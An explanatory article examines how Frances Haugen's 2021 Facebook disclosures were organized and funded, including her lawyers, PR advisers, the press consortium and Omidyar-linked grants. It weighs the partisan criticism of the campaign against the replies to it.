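# The Funding and Coordination of Frances Haugen's Facebook Disclosures: The Criticism and the Replies

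## How were Haugen's disclosures organized, and who helped her?

Frances Haugen is an American engineer and former Facebook product manager who gave a large collection of the company's internal documents to US regulators, members of Congress and the press in 2021. She had worked on algorithms at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before she joined Facebook in June 2019, where her team dealt with political misinformation. She left in May 2021. Since then she has testified to legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union, founded a nonprofit and published a memoir. When Aaron Sorkin's film about her was released, Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *'The Social Reckoning' is Frances Haugen’s story, not Mark Zuckerberg’s* that she had lately been supporting whistleblowers at AI companies.

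Haugen disclosed 22,000 pages, according to the host of WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023). Much of the material was research by other Facebook employees. Some had found that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for teenagers. Others had studied what Facebook's software recommended to new users. For a study called "Carol's Journey", researchers invented a user named Carol, and within two days the software was recommending conspiracy theories to her, according to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021). Haugen's central accusation was that the company knew about such harms and told the public and its investors something else.

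A newspaper reporter, a legal nonprofit, a Harvard law professor and a public relations firm helped Haugen get the documents out. Facebook and some commentators soon called the result an orchestrated campaign. How well that description fits depends a good deal on when each helper got involved.

### The reporter

Haugen's first contact was with a reporter, Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal, whom she met in early December 2020 on a hiking trail in Oakland, California. Ben Smith, then the media columnist of The New York Times, described the meeting in an October 2021 column that the Deccan Herald republished. Haugen told Smith that she had "auditioned" Horwitz for a while and picked him partly because he was less sensationalistic than the alternatives. She also admired his reporting on Facebook's part in spreading violent Hindu nationalism in India.

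Haugen and Horwitz gave a fuller account in an onstage conversation two years later, which Hendrix (2022) transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*. Haugen said that Horwitz approached her first, but that she got in touch on the day Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the group that worked on elections and misinformation. She took the decision as a sign that the company would not reform without outside pressure. She was hard to reach for some months because she was working on counterespionage and assumed that someone might be watching her devices.

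Horwitz said he could never tell Haugen that he wanted her to do a particular thing, because the Journal would have thought it improper, but he also said, "I was pushing you." Haugen agreed and thanked him, saying his questions had taught her what the public did not yet understand and that she had looked for documents accordingly. So an outsider, a journalist working on a story, did influence what she collected.

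Most of the pressure fell at the end. Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico and then learned that Facebook did not let employees live in a US territory, which left her about a month to return or resign. Horwitz flew out to join her. She was now searching parts of Facebook's systems that had nothing to do with her job, and she expected the company to catch her. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, that probably at least half of what she got out came out in a couple of weeks. She photographed the documents one at a time. (Sorkin's film is a poor guide to the order of events. Haugen calls it "inspired by" her story and says that it compresses the timeline.)

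### Whistleblower Aid and the decision to go to the SEC

By then she also had a lawyer, John Tye, who had founded the nonprofit law office Whistleblower Aid in 2017. As a State Department official in 2014, Tye had spent about $13,000 on lawyers to raise concerns about National Security Agency surveillance through official channels. Whistleblower Aid does not charge its clients. The Information listed its services as legal representation, mental health care, physical security and media strategy, and reported that Libby Liu became its chief executive in spring 2021, shortly before Haugen became a client.

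The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower Says Facebook ‘Chooses Profits Over Safety’* (2021) also dated Haugen's first contact with Tye to that spring. A mutual connection put them in touch, and Tye's team gave her the alias "Sean". Quartz's later profile, *Frances Haugen knew it was time to blow the whistle at Facebook*, loosely places her approach to a whistleblowing nonprofit in late 2020, before she began to collect files. The spring date has better support because it comes from reporting at the time and fits the date of Liu's arrival. If it is right, Haugen had been talking to Horwitz for months before Whistleblower Aid knew who she was.

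Tye explained his strategy to Julia Angwin in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021). He first advised Haugen to file disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to treat Facebook as an adversary. Tye told her that filing with the SEC triggers protection against retaliation under the federal Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley acts, even if the agency never acts on the complaint, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to bring a case. Under the SEC's whistleblower program, a person whose information leads to a successful case can also receive 10 to 30 percent of what the agency recovers.

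Because harm to teenagers is not in itself a securities offense, the lawyers had to argue in their SEC filings that Facebook had misled investors about it. Tye told NPR that Haugen had filed at least eight complaints (MTPR, 2021). Their subjects included hate speech, the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and Instagram's effect on teenage girls. Each came with a cover letter that contrasted public statements by Mark Zuckerberg and other executives with the company's internal research. Whistleblower Aid later filed two more complaints, on misinformation about covid and climate change, according to The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen’s lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors*.

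The protection this gave her was less certain than Tye's advice might suggest. Angwin pointed out that the law seemed to protect current employees, and Haugen had left in May. Tye replied that courts had applied other federal statutes to retaliation after employment ended, and that he expected them to read these two the same way. He added that no employer may block communication with the SEC or Congress, and that Haugen's confidentiality agreement said so. Neither argument clearly covers giving documents to a newspaper. In a Journal article excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Greg Keating Quoted in the Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen*, specialists in whistleblower law said her position was uncertain as she spoke in public. Tye still feared a lawsuit, since even a frivolous one could ruin her.

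Besides its work on the filings, Whistleblower Aid assembled a team to redact the documents before they reached Congress, and it paid for security, media coaches, consultants, travel and computer hardware. After the SEC filing, Haugen and her lawyers contacted Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, who had held a hearing on children's online safety in May. Blumenthal said she first visited his office in late summer. Tye said some documents also went to five state attorneys general. None went to the Federal Trade Commission, which was suing Facebook on antitrust grounds, and Haugen said publicly that she did not favor breaking up the company.

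### Going public

Haugen at first wanted to stay anonymous. Tye told her that this was reasonable but that she could not then have much of a public voice on policy, and he believes her wish to speak decided the matter. In the conversation with Horwitz that Hendrix transcribed, Haugen recalled a blunter argument from her lawyers, who told her it was "delusional" to think that Facebook would not expose her. Once the Journal asked for comment, the company could trace who had opened which files, and it would then control how the public first heard of her. The decision to go public was not final until August 2021.

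The Journal began its series, the Facebook Files, on September 13. Haugen revealed her identity on the CBS program "60 Minutes" on October 3 and testified before a Senate committee on October 5. A Twitter account, a personal website and a fundraising page went online around the time of the broadcast. The Information credited Whistleblower Aid with managing the media rollout, helping to organize the hearing and flying her to Washington.

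Two more of Haugen's helpers became publicly known during these weeks. Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, volunteered as her lawyer. Bill Burton, who had been a press aide in the Obama White House, advised her on communications through his firm, Bryson Gillette. The day after the "60 Minutes" broadcast, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported his role in *Top Democratic Operative Bill Burton Advising Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), citing one source with direct knowledge and about six with indirect knowledge. Lessig told Smith that he had brought Burton in himself in September, when the Journal's reporting was already under way.

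Lessig was on Haugen's side, so his word alone doesn't settle the date, but it fits what she later said about her preparation. She said she received no media training until five days before she recorded the "60 Minutes" interview, around the time the Journal's first article appeared. If a public relations firm had been running the project since the spring, it would probably have started training her sooner.

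Haugen was not entirely happy with the help she got. She said in 2022 that Whistleblower Aid was important for national security whistleblowers but not necessarily a good fit for her. Other parties told her she needed different support, and she did not know how to judge between them or what their interests were. "60 Minutes" published some of her SEC cover letters without her permission, preempting stories that Horwitz was still preparing. In her view, the process came very close to disaster. Her account is hard to reconcile with the idea of a smoothly run operation. It also lends the critics some support, because she could not always tell whose interests the people around her were serving.

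### The consortium

On October 7 Burton's firm invited Horwitz and two of his editors to a video call with journalists from rival outlets. Haugen offered the group redacted copies of the documents. "This is a little awkward," one of the Journal editors said, and the Journal team left before the call ended. Smith's column in the Deccan Herald is still the most detailed account of what followed. The group grew to 17 US outlets besides the Journal, among them The Associated Press, CNN, NBC News, The Atlantic, Fox Business and The New York Times. There was also a parallel group in Europe.

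Haugen has given two explanations for sharing the documents with a consortium of news organizations beyond the Journal. The first is that she had wanted outlets outside the English-speaking world to have them from the beginning. She raised this with Horwitz in July, before a medical emergency in her household took up the next month. She also thought the Journal could have published more about countries where English is not the main language. The second is that her press team warned her that outlets which felt slighted by the Journal's exclusive would focus their coverage on her unless she gave them access. The influence of professional advisers is clearer in the consortium than in any other part of the release.

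Participants received the documents in batches and agreed not to publish before Monday, October 25. According to Smith, the outlets were to set this embargo themselves, and Burton's firm would help manage the process. Facebook, which publicly called the project a "gotcha" campaign, said that the PR team had set the schedule. The journalists coordinated on Slack, a messaging service, in a group they named "Apparently we're a consortium now". A reporter for The Verge told the others that it was the weirdest thing he had ever been part of. The Information asked to join, but a participant told it that the group was taking no new members.

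The embargo failed on Friday, October 22, three days early. A Times reporter told the group that his paper was about to publish an article on the Capitol riot, using documents it had obtained before the consortium existed. The Times said the rules allowed this. In response, NBC News published its own story and left the arrangement, and others followed over the weekend. Most outlets called their coverage the Facebook Papers, after a Times reporter objected that using the Journal's title would give the Journal free advertising.

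Journalists had worked together on large leaks before. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists coordinated hundreds of reporters on the Panama Papers, a leak of more than 11 million documents about offshore finance. The reporters read the files on a secure server and coordinated their publication. The journalists set the terms. "You can't afford to have the source dictate the story," the consortium's director, Gerard Ryle, told Smith. Haugen kept more control. She decided who received the documents, and her advisers managed the handover, but the outlets still chose their own subjects and wrote their own articles. Columbia Journalism Review also noted that earlier collaborations had seldom brought together so many direct rivals from one country.

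### What "orchestrated" can mean

People who called the release orchestrated were making several claims at once, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to establish is that professionals managed the release, because the people involved say so. *'Someone was needed'*, a review of Haugen's memoir in Australian Book Review, says the book shows a whole network of lawyers, media advisers, journalists and politicians behind her success. The claim that outside donors, including groups in Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network, paid for some of the work is separate and depends on grants and dates. Concealment is a separate question from funding, since donors can pay openly and unpaid advisers can work in secret. It depends on what Haugen's side disclosed and when. The question is fair because the Free Beacon had to rely on unnamed sources for Burton's role.

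The most serious charge is that funders or the Democratic Party directed what Haugen disclosed. The timing of her document collection is evidence against this. She had finished collecting the documents by the time she left Facebook in May, about four months before Lessig says he recruited Burton. Horwitz also told Smith that he had seen "zero evidence" of any other entity's involvement. But advisers who arrived in September could still have influenced her testimony, her choice of audiences or the remedies she proposed.

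Facebook's complaint that the documents gave a selective picture of the company does not depend on who funded or helped Haugen. A public relations firm's help would not make the documents unrepresentative, and Haugen could have chosen unrepresentative ones while working alone. She gathered much of the material in a few hurried weeks, guided by a reporter's questions, so the selection is probably somewhat uneven. Judging whether it misled anyone requires comparing the documents with the rest of Facebook's research.

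## What did Omidyar's organizations pay for, and what did others pay for?

Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, gives money through several organizations he and his wife Pam set up. On October 20, 2021, Politico reported that some of them were helping Haugen. According to The Hill's summary of the report, *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, Omidyar had donated $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid in 2020, and Luminate, one of his philanthropic organizations, was overseeing Haugen's press and government relations in Europe. Bill Burton, her spokesman in the United States, also led public affairs for the Center for Humane Technology, an Omidyar-funded nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design. Haugen had appeared on the center's podcast that month.

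The grant went to the law office months before Haugen became its client. Luminate worked for Haugen herself, and neither has published what that work cost. Burton also worked for the Center for Humane Technology, but the money for the Center does not by itself show who paid him to work for Haugen.

### The grants to Whistleblower Aid

News outlets that repeated the $150,000 figure disagreed about who had paid it. Newser's *Frances Haugen's Fight Has a Billionaire Backer* (2021) and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Facebook Whistleblower Backed By Left-Wing Tech Billionaire Pierre Omidyar* named Luminate. Fast Company's *Meet the tech billionaire behind the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021) credited "his foundation", and The Week's *The founder of eBay is reportedly helping Frances Haugen take on Facebook* used similar words.

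The payer was most likely Democracy Fund, a grantmaker that began inside Omidyar Network and separated from it in 2014. Democracy Fund's *Grants Database* lists a $300,000 grant to "Values United d/b/a Whistleblower Aid" for general operating support from December 2020 to November 2022. Half of that is $150,000, so the payment Politico reported was probably the first year's, though the database does not include a payment schedule. Omidyar Network's own grantmaking fund probably was not the payer, because Whistleblower Aid is not on the list of 2020 recipients compiled by InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. Luminate could have made a separate grant of the same size, but neither outlet that named Luminate cited a record of one.

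An earlier grant, $200,000 to Whistleblower Aid for general operating support, came from Democracy Fund Voice, Democracy Fund's lobbying affiliate. The grant is listed in a tax-return schedule on ProPublica. The schedule is missing the filer's name, but its 31 entries add up to $7,370,000, exactly the 2019 grant total in InfluenceWatch's *Democracy Fund Voice*. Democracy Fund then made three more grants of $200,000, starting in December of 2022, 2023 and 2024.

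The table compares these grants with the revenue Whistleblower Aid reported on its Form 990, the yearly tax return of a US nonprofit, as collected in ProPublica's *Values United*.

| Year awarded | Payer | Grant | Whistleblower Aid's revenue that year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Democracy Fund Voice | $200,000 | $1,407,915 | 14% |
| 2020 | Democracy Fund | $300,000 over two years | $2,458,218 | 6% for half, 12% for all |
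| 2022 | Democracy Fund | $200,000 | $3,716,490 | 5% |
| 2023 | Democracy Fund | $200,000 | $1,256,759 | 16% |
| 2024 | Democracy Fund | $200,000 | $1,362,547 | 15% |

The shares assume that Whistleblower Aid counted each grant as income in the year it was awarded. US accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record an unconditional multiyear grant in full when the donor promises it, so 12 percent may be closer to the share in the 2020 return. From 2019 to 2024, the known grants come to $1.1 million, or about 9 percent of Whistleblower Aid's revenue. The true figure could be higher if other Omidyar organizations gave money that these records do not cover.

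A donor that supplies 6 or even 12 percent of an organization's income does not sustain it alone. But at the end of 2020 Whistleblower Aid owed about $1 million more than it owned, so an unrestricted two-year commitment was probably worth more to it than the percentage suggests. The percentage also doesn't show whether anyone at Democracy Fund ever discussed a case with Tye.

Democracy Fund's grant began in December 2020, and Haugen did not contact Tye until the following spring, so the funder cannot have made the grant for her case. But the grant ran until November 2022, so Omidyar's money helped fund the office while it represented her. Democracy Fund may well have made the second payment after she became a client.

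The 2019 grant of $200,000 does not fit Tye's description of Whistleblower Aid's funding that year. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, ‘Whistleblower Aid’ Sees Uptick in Informants*, published on September 13, 2019, Tye said that about 200 donors had given roughly $35,000 in total, and that there had been three "low five-figure donations". But InfluenceWatch's *Whistleblower Aid* cites a page about the grant on Democracy Fund Voice's own website, dated March 27, 2019.

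The two accounts are compatible if the money arrived after the interview. If Tye's figures were complete, most of that year's income must have arrived after it too, because his figures fall far short of the $1.4 million on the tax return. A late surge is plausible because, within weeks of the interview, Whistleblower Aid became widely known for its part in the complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. If the money arrived before the interview, Tye left out his largest known institutional donor. The available records do not show when it arrived.

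### Luminate's work and the payment of Burton's firm

Luminate's help reached Haugen much later than these grants. Ben Smith wrote in his Times column, as republished by the Deccan Herald, that the Omidyar groups began working with her in October 2021. That fits Newser's account of a Politico source, who said Omidyar and his organizations offered her "financial investments" for the future after she had gone public. By then she had long since collected the documents and filed complaints with the SEC, and the Journal had begun its series.

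That left Europe, where Haugen was due before the British Parliament on October 25 and had appearances planned in Belgium and France in November. Whoever manages a witness's government relations can affect which officials she meets and what they expect her to talk about. Luminate also had its own policies to promote. Its *New evidence of Facebook harms must lead to greater oversight* called for rules on product design and on how platforms make money, and for laws requiring companies to release more data. Luminate also complained that the largest companies used their market power to restrict competitors.

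Haugen differed from her backers on antitrust. Omidyar Network circulated a paper in 2020 on how Facebook might have violated antitrust law, but Haugen said publicly that she did not want the company broken up. This is modest evidence that she was not simply repeating her supporters' positions, though it does not rule out their influence on other subjects, where she and they already agreed.

The connection through the Center for Humane Technology is weaker. Omidyar Network's fund gave the center $400,000 in 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's grant list, which misspells the recipient's name. Burton's work for the center shows that he and Haugen's other backers moved in the same circles. Showing that Omidyar paid for the media campaign would require knowing who paid Burton's firm for its work on Haugen's behalf.

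Reports of that payment are less conclusive than they look. The Hill wrote that Omidyar had supported Haugen and "the public relations firm helping her". Politico's own wording, reprinted in RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), was that his money had boosted Haugen and "the public relations operation". That operation could include Luminate's work in Europe, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean a payment to Burton.

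The journalist Glenn Greenwald makes a more specific claim in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*. He quotes Smith's column as reporting that donors including Omidyar-backed groups paid Burton's firm. The copy of the column in the Deccan Herald doesn't include that sentence. Newspapers often revise columns online after other outlets have copied them, so the difference doesn't mean that Greenwald invented the line, but the claim rests on his quotation. If the quotation is accurate, Omidyar's groups helped pay the firm that arranged the consortium, which would link them more closely to the release of the documents than any of the grants do.

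### Who paid for the rest

Tye told The Markup in October 2021 that Whistleblower Aid had already paid out "well over a quarter million dollars" on Haugen's case. That amount is at least 11 percent of the organization's spending for 2021. Whistleblower Aid paid hundreds of thousands of dollars of it before the public knew there was a Facebook whistleblower.

Tye said this order of events makes such cases hard to finance. A charity can usually ask donors to support next year's project, but his lawyers cannot talk about a client until most of the work is over, so they depend on earlier donations that were not tied to a particular case. The grants from Democracy Fund and other foundations were of this kind.

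The public appeal came late and raised much less than the case cost. Whistleblower Aid's GoFundMe page, *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*, raised $67,114 of its $100,000 goal from 1,071 donors, an average of about $63. More than $57,000 of that had arrived by October 21, 2021. One passage on the page still describes the whistleblower as anonymous, so Whistleblower Aid must have written part of the text before Haugen appeared on "60 Minutes". The donations go to the organization, not to Haugen personally, and pay for legal and "strategic" support. Any surplus may go to other clients. Even if all the money went to her case, it would have covered about a quarter of the minimum cost that Tye gave.

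Tye may have put in more than any foundation. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had spent his entire inheritance, about $1.5 million in Berkshire Hathaway stock, on starting the organization. The money paid for secure devices, advertisements in the Washington subway, and an encrypted system that clients could use to make contact. He took no salary in those years, though some of it was deferred. According to notes to the 2020 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, he then received his $200,000 salary for the year and $427,980 owed from 2019 and before, and forgave the rest of what he was owed.

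The Endeavor Foundation gave $100,000 in 2020, at least $101,000 in 2021, and at least $200,000 in each of 2022 and 2023, according to a list that Granted AI drew from tax filings. The list repeats some entries, so the totals could be higher. The Hewlett Foundation's *Whistleblower Aid* records a grant of $100,000 in June 2024.

In 2020 the grants from Democracy Fund and Endeavor together came to between 10 and 16 percent of Whistleblower Aid's revenue, depending on how it booked the two-year grant. The source of the rest is unknown, because the public version of a Form 990 generally leaves out donors' names. Greenwald called Omidyar "the major financial supporter" of Haugen's public relations and legal network. Democracy Fund is the largest institutional donor that can be identified for 2020, but the sums on record are far too small to show that Omidyar paid for most of the legal work. No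 sums have been published for the public relations work, so that part of the claim can't be checked.

Haugen and her lawyers also stood to gain from the case. The SEC program pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of a penalty, so a $100 million penalty would bring between $10 million and $30 million. AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*, an entry in a directory for people who want to report problems at AI companies, lists no fees for the organization's services except a "small contingency" on SEC awards. The entry gives no percentage and is several years newer than Haugen's case, so her terms may have differed. A possible share in an award gives a law office a reason to build a strong securities case, whoever its donors are. That share was only a prospect at the time, and Whistleblower Aid reported no income from its services on its tax returns for 2019 through 2021.

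The publicity from the case improved Whistleblower Aid's finances only briefly. Its revenue rose to $3.7 million in 2022, when it reported its first income from services, $353,085, and had a surplus of almost $1.7 million. Revenue then fell by two-thirds. In 2024, the latest year on file, the organization took in $1,362,547 and spent $2,141,858, and its debts again exceeded its assets, by $517,261. Democracy Fund's $200,000 a year is therefore a larger share of its income than when Haugen came forward.

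### What Haugen and her supporters said about the money

Haugen told Smith in their interview that she had her own financial resources and had accepted help from Omidyar-backed nonprofits only for travel and similar expenses. She said she had no money worries for now because she "did buy crypto at the right time". The Wall Street Journal reported that she accepted limited assistance but no money.

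The statements agree if the groups bought Haugen's tickets and hotel rooms directly, but conflict slightly if they reimbursed her, since a reimbursement is money. The larger problem is that both statements leave out Luminate's staff time on press and government relations, a service few people would consider a travel expense. In her answer, Haugen also didn't mention Omidyar's indirect support through the law office. Tye told The Markup that Haugen "couldn't afford this stuff on her own", meaning the lawyers, the security and the team that redacted the documents.

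Tye's remark and Haugen's are consistent, because a person can have enough savings to live on without being able to pay for a legal campaign against one of the world's largest companies. Haugen's answer is credible as a denial that Omidyar supported her personally, but it is an incomplete account of who paid for the whole effort.

Whistleblower Aid appears to have made no direct public comment on the Omidyar money. Neither Haugen nor Luminate replied when the Daily Caller News Foundation asked. Omidyar Network answered Politico's request for comment by pointing to a blog post it had published that day, according to The Verge (2021). In the post, it thanked the "brave people" who had called out large technology companies and credited them with getting policymakers to act.

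### Was the support hidden?

Omidyar's organizations had been open about their general interest in supporting whistleblowers months before Haugen contacted a lawyer. The Democracy Fund Voice page on the 2019 grant was online by September 2020, when InfluenceWatch consulted it, before Haugen had met Horwitz or Tye. On February 9, 2021, Omidyar Network held an online event on supporting whistleblowers in the technology industry (the slides are available as Omidyar Network's *Tech Whistleblowing*, 2021). Its staff and Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee who had spoken out about discrimination, presented plans for guides to legal advice, media training and security. They were also considering relief funds for workers who had lost their jobs.

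The help for Haugen herself was less visible. Politico described it as "behind-the-scenes" and "previously unreported". Luminate's statement is undated, but it names Haugen, who revealed her identity on October 3, and Fast Company had quoted it by October 21. It may have appeared before Politico's report or in response to it. In the statement, Luminate promised to "directly support efforts that enable a broad public debate" about her evidence. Luminate did not mention that it was handling her press and government relations in Europe, which European legislators would have wanted to know.

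If the work began in October, as Smith reported, it went undisclosed for less than three weeks, and it was public five days before Haugen testified in London. The delay was short, and nothing suggests that anyone lied, but the disclosure came from a reporter. In its slides at the February event, Omidyar Network had said of the guides it was planning that "funding and all contributions must be clearly stated". Luminate could have met the same standard by adding one sentence to its statement.

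## Why did Facebook and conservative critics call it a partisan campaign, and what was the reply?

After Haugen testified to the Senate on October 5, 2021, Facebook publicly questioned how much she knew. In a statement quoted in *No evidence whistleblower Frances Haugen was planted by Facebook* (McCarthy, 2021), the company said that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had "never attended a decision-point meeting with C-level executives". It added that she had said more than six times in her testimony that she did not work on the subject in question. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, wrote on Twitter that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic", according to Media Matters, a liberal press-monitoring group.

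These statements about her job appear to be accurate. In the conversation that Hendrix transcribed, Horwitz said she had opened an Instagram slideshow made for Zuckerberg although she never worked on Instagram. Her rank has little bearing on the research, which other employees wrote, but it matters more for her conclusions about motive. She told the Senate that Facebook "consistently resolved these conflicts in favor of its own profits", and someone who did not attend the executives' meetings can only infer their reasons.

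Samidh Chakrabarti, who founded Facebook's civic-integrity team and ran it for six years, wrote on Twitter that he had managed numerous people and led many meetings with top executives, and that he found the calls for algorithmic regulation, open research and independent oversight "entirely valid for debate". The Wall Street Journal quoted him in a December 2021 article, which Fox Business republished as *Facebook's pushback*. The Journal dates the tweet to September, but its wording follows Facebook's October statement so closely that he was probably answering that statement.

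### The "gotcha" statement

On October 18, a week before the consortium planned to publish, Facebook's vice president of communications, John Pinette, said that more than 30 journalists were finishing a coordinated series of articles. He said Facebook had heard that they got the documents by accepting conditions and a schedule from a PR team. He called the project an "orchestrated 'gotcha' campaign." The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published his statement in full.

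Journalists mocked him for it, Columbia Journalism Review reported, pointing out that Facebook sets embargoes too, as does nearly every other major company. An embargo gives reporters time to read the same material without committing them to a conclusion. The outlets had agreed on a date, as Facebook said, but that was no sign of bad faith.

Pinette's other complaint, that nobody could draw fair conclusions about Facebook from "a curated selection out of millions of documents", is harder to dismiss. He added that employees share unfinished work and debate options that the company may never adopt. Haugen's hurried selection cannot show how often Facebook ignored its researchers or how much of their work found no harm, but it can show that people at the company knew about a particular harm by a particular date, which was central to her SEC complaints.

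The choice of figures can greatly change how the Instagram research looks. One in five American teenagers said the app made them feel worse, and 42 percent said it made them feel better. Both figures appear in *Facebook needs to empower parents, not censor political speech* (2021), an editorial that ran in West Hawaii Today. Readers need both, since the first alone would mislead them about the typical teenager and the second alone would hide a large group who said they felt worse. The editorial took the figures from internal research that it discussed as part of Haugen's disclosures, so she does not seem to have removed results that favored the company.

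Horwitz also said that Haugen allowed the Journal to publish the documents in full, and that the Journal chose not to. Someone who wanted to hide the context of her quotations would be unlikely to allow that, although full publication would still have left out everything she did not copy.

Only Facebook could supply the rest, but according to the Journal, it restricted access to internal discussions of research on subjects such as mental health and radicalization. Researchers said they had to submit sensitive work to company lawyers, who sometimes asked them to cut examples of problems. Facebook acknowledged changing its research operations and promised to continue the research. The restrictions made it harder for anyone outside the company to test Pinette's complaint, though they may have been an ordinary defense against leaks.

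### What Facebook did in private

According to the same Journal article, Facebook's Washington team began calling lawmakers and advocacy groups on the right the day after Haugen appeared on "60 Minutes" to tell them that she was trying to help Democrats. Josh Althouse, a former aide to the Republican House speaker Paul Ryan, made some of the calls. Company representatives also alleged to reporters that she was a proxy for Omidyar.

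Facebook's lobbyists later gave Democratic staffers a different message, warning that Republicans were focused on the company's ban on posts supporting Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager who had killed two people during unrest in Wisconsin and whom a jury later acquitted. People in both parties who knew about the outreach told the Journal that Facebook wanted to divide lawmakers before they could agree on tougher rules. According to Harvard Gazette's *Exploring the dark, puzzling inner workings of Facebook* (2021), Horwitz said at Harvard that autumn that Facebook is "deeply partisan in favor of Facebook", a view that fits the reported calls.

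The company also considered suing Haugen, but decided the public would see a suit as an attempt to silence a whistleblower. Zuckerberg wanted a more forceful response, and the board members Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen encouraged him, but Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, and others advised restraint. The company settled on a written statement under Clegg's name, accusing the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of cherry-picking documents but accepting that scrutiny of Facebook was legitimate.

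Nearly all of this comes from people the Journal did not name, and the Journal was not a neutral party, since it had published the Facebook Files and Facebook had attacked its reporting. Stone told the paper, "When our work is being mischaracterized, we're not going to apologize," and said the company would defend its record. The article contains no denial from him of the calls, although a Facebook spokesman disputed its account of whether the board had discussed hiring a senior outsider. David Bozell, president of the conservative group ForAmerica, was the one person who spoke on the record about being contacted. He said Facebook got in touch with him after Haugen went public but that they did not discuss her.

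Even if the calls happened as described, they don't show that Facebook invented the partisan charge or that the charge was false. The Journal itself wrote that Haugen's television appearance had already led some conservative media figures to doubt her motives. The Washington Free Beacon reported at the time that Bill Burton and several reporters had been open about his work for her, so the Free Beacon could have learned of it without Facebook's help.

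### Donations and Democratic consultants

Haugen's political donations are the best-documented part of the conservative case. The Daily Wire's *Facebook Whistleblower Is Leftist Activist* counted more than twenty federal contributions since 2016, all to Democrats. In January 2020 she gave to the campaign of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and to a political action committee linked to her. The Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee was among her most frequent recipients. The Federalist, another conservative site, found more than 40 donations since 2015, totaling over $2,000, while the Journal put the total at just under $2,000 over five years.

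The counts do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and a gift made through ActBlue, a platform that passes money to Democratic candidates, can appear twice in federal records. By the Journal's figure, she gave about $400 a year. That is good evidence that she preferred Democrats, but not that she was working for them, since political parties pay their operatives rather than collect money from them.

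The argument based on Burton's firm is about Haugen's associates. Burton had worked in the Obama White House and founded Priorities USA Action, a large Democratic fundraising committee. The Daily Wire's *Facebook ‘Whistleblower’ Is Working With Jen Psaki’s Former PR Firm* listed former aides to Elizabeth Warren, Hillary Clinton and Cory Booker among his colleagues. Jen Psaki, President Biden's press secretary in 2021, had advised the firm but left in September 2020, a year before Lessig says he brought Burton in.

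The Free Beacon concluded that Burton's involvement with Haugen "suggests that her argument is part of a broader Democratic initiative". Its most specific evidence was that Burton had likened social media companies to cigarette makers who adjusted nicotine levels to keep customers addicted, and that Haugen's prepared testimony also mentioned tobacco companies that had hidden the harm they caused. Burton may well have suggested the line, but its presence in Haugen's opening statement would show at most that a consultant helped write the statement. The comparison was common enough that Senator Blumenthal also spoke of "a Big Tobacco moment".

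Bryson Gillette later described the job in an awards entry on WARC, a marketing research service. The firm said it had worked with Haugen and her legal advisers "in a matter of weeks" on a communications plan, which included her television debut, a website and multiple appearances before Congress. The plan was "focused on generating regulatory change and cultural transformation". An agency competing for an award has reason to exaggerate its role, but the entry confirms that the publicity had a political goal, and the short timetable fits Lessig's account that the firm arrived in September.

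The Journal's editorial page was also suspicious of Burton. It wrote that Haugen's appearance "seems to have been midwifed by Bill Burton", according to Ben Smith's column in the Deccan Herald. The editors mainly worried that Democrats would use her testimony to press Facebook into censoring more speech. Despite their suspicion of Burton, they called Haugen's concern about teenagers legitimate and said Facebook had done little about it. They wanted Congress to push for more parental control.

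Other writers made larger claims on weaker evidence. The Daily Wire repeated a suggestion that Haugen "appears to have been part of the team" that suppressed the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden shortly before the 2020 election. The suggestion is based on her membership of the civic-integrity team, and the article does not describe anything she did about the story. It is also hard to reconcile with Facebook's complaint, quoted in the same article, that she was too far from the executives to understand their decisions.

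RealClearInvestigations' *Facebook's Fake Whistleblower?* (2021) went further, calling Haugen "a political operative engaged in a campaign of corporate espionage". It described an operation meant to weaken or destroy a network that progressive elites saw as central to conservative communication. Her opposition to breaking up Facebook does not fit that purpose. A rival theory was that Facebook itself had planted her to give it an excuse to censor more. Posts with a viral image making this claim drew nearly 25,000 interactions on Facebook and Instagram before McCarthy, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no evidence for it.

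### The lawyers from the first Trump impeachment

Conservatives could point to links between Haugen's lawyers and President Trump's first impeachment. Mark Zaid, who founded Whistleblower Aid with John Tye, had represented the intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president led to the impeachment. The Daily Wire reported that Andrew Bakaj, who led the official's legal team, was also working with Haugen. It noted that Bakaj had once worked for Democratic senators and described Tye as a former Obama State Department official.

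The Daily Wire described a common method behind Haugen's complaint and the one in the Ukraine case. It said political and legal professionals had prepared both, and that the official in the Ukraine case had met the staff of Adam Schiff, a leading Democrat, before filing. The comparison is fair regarding the lawyers but weaker regarding contact with Congress, because Haugen's side approached a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, as well as Blumenthal, and did so after the SEC filing.

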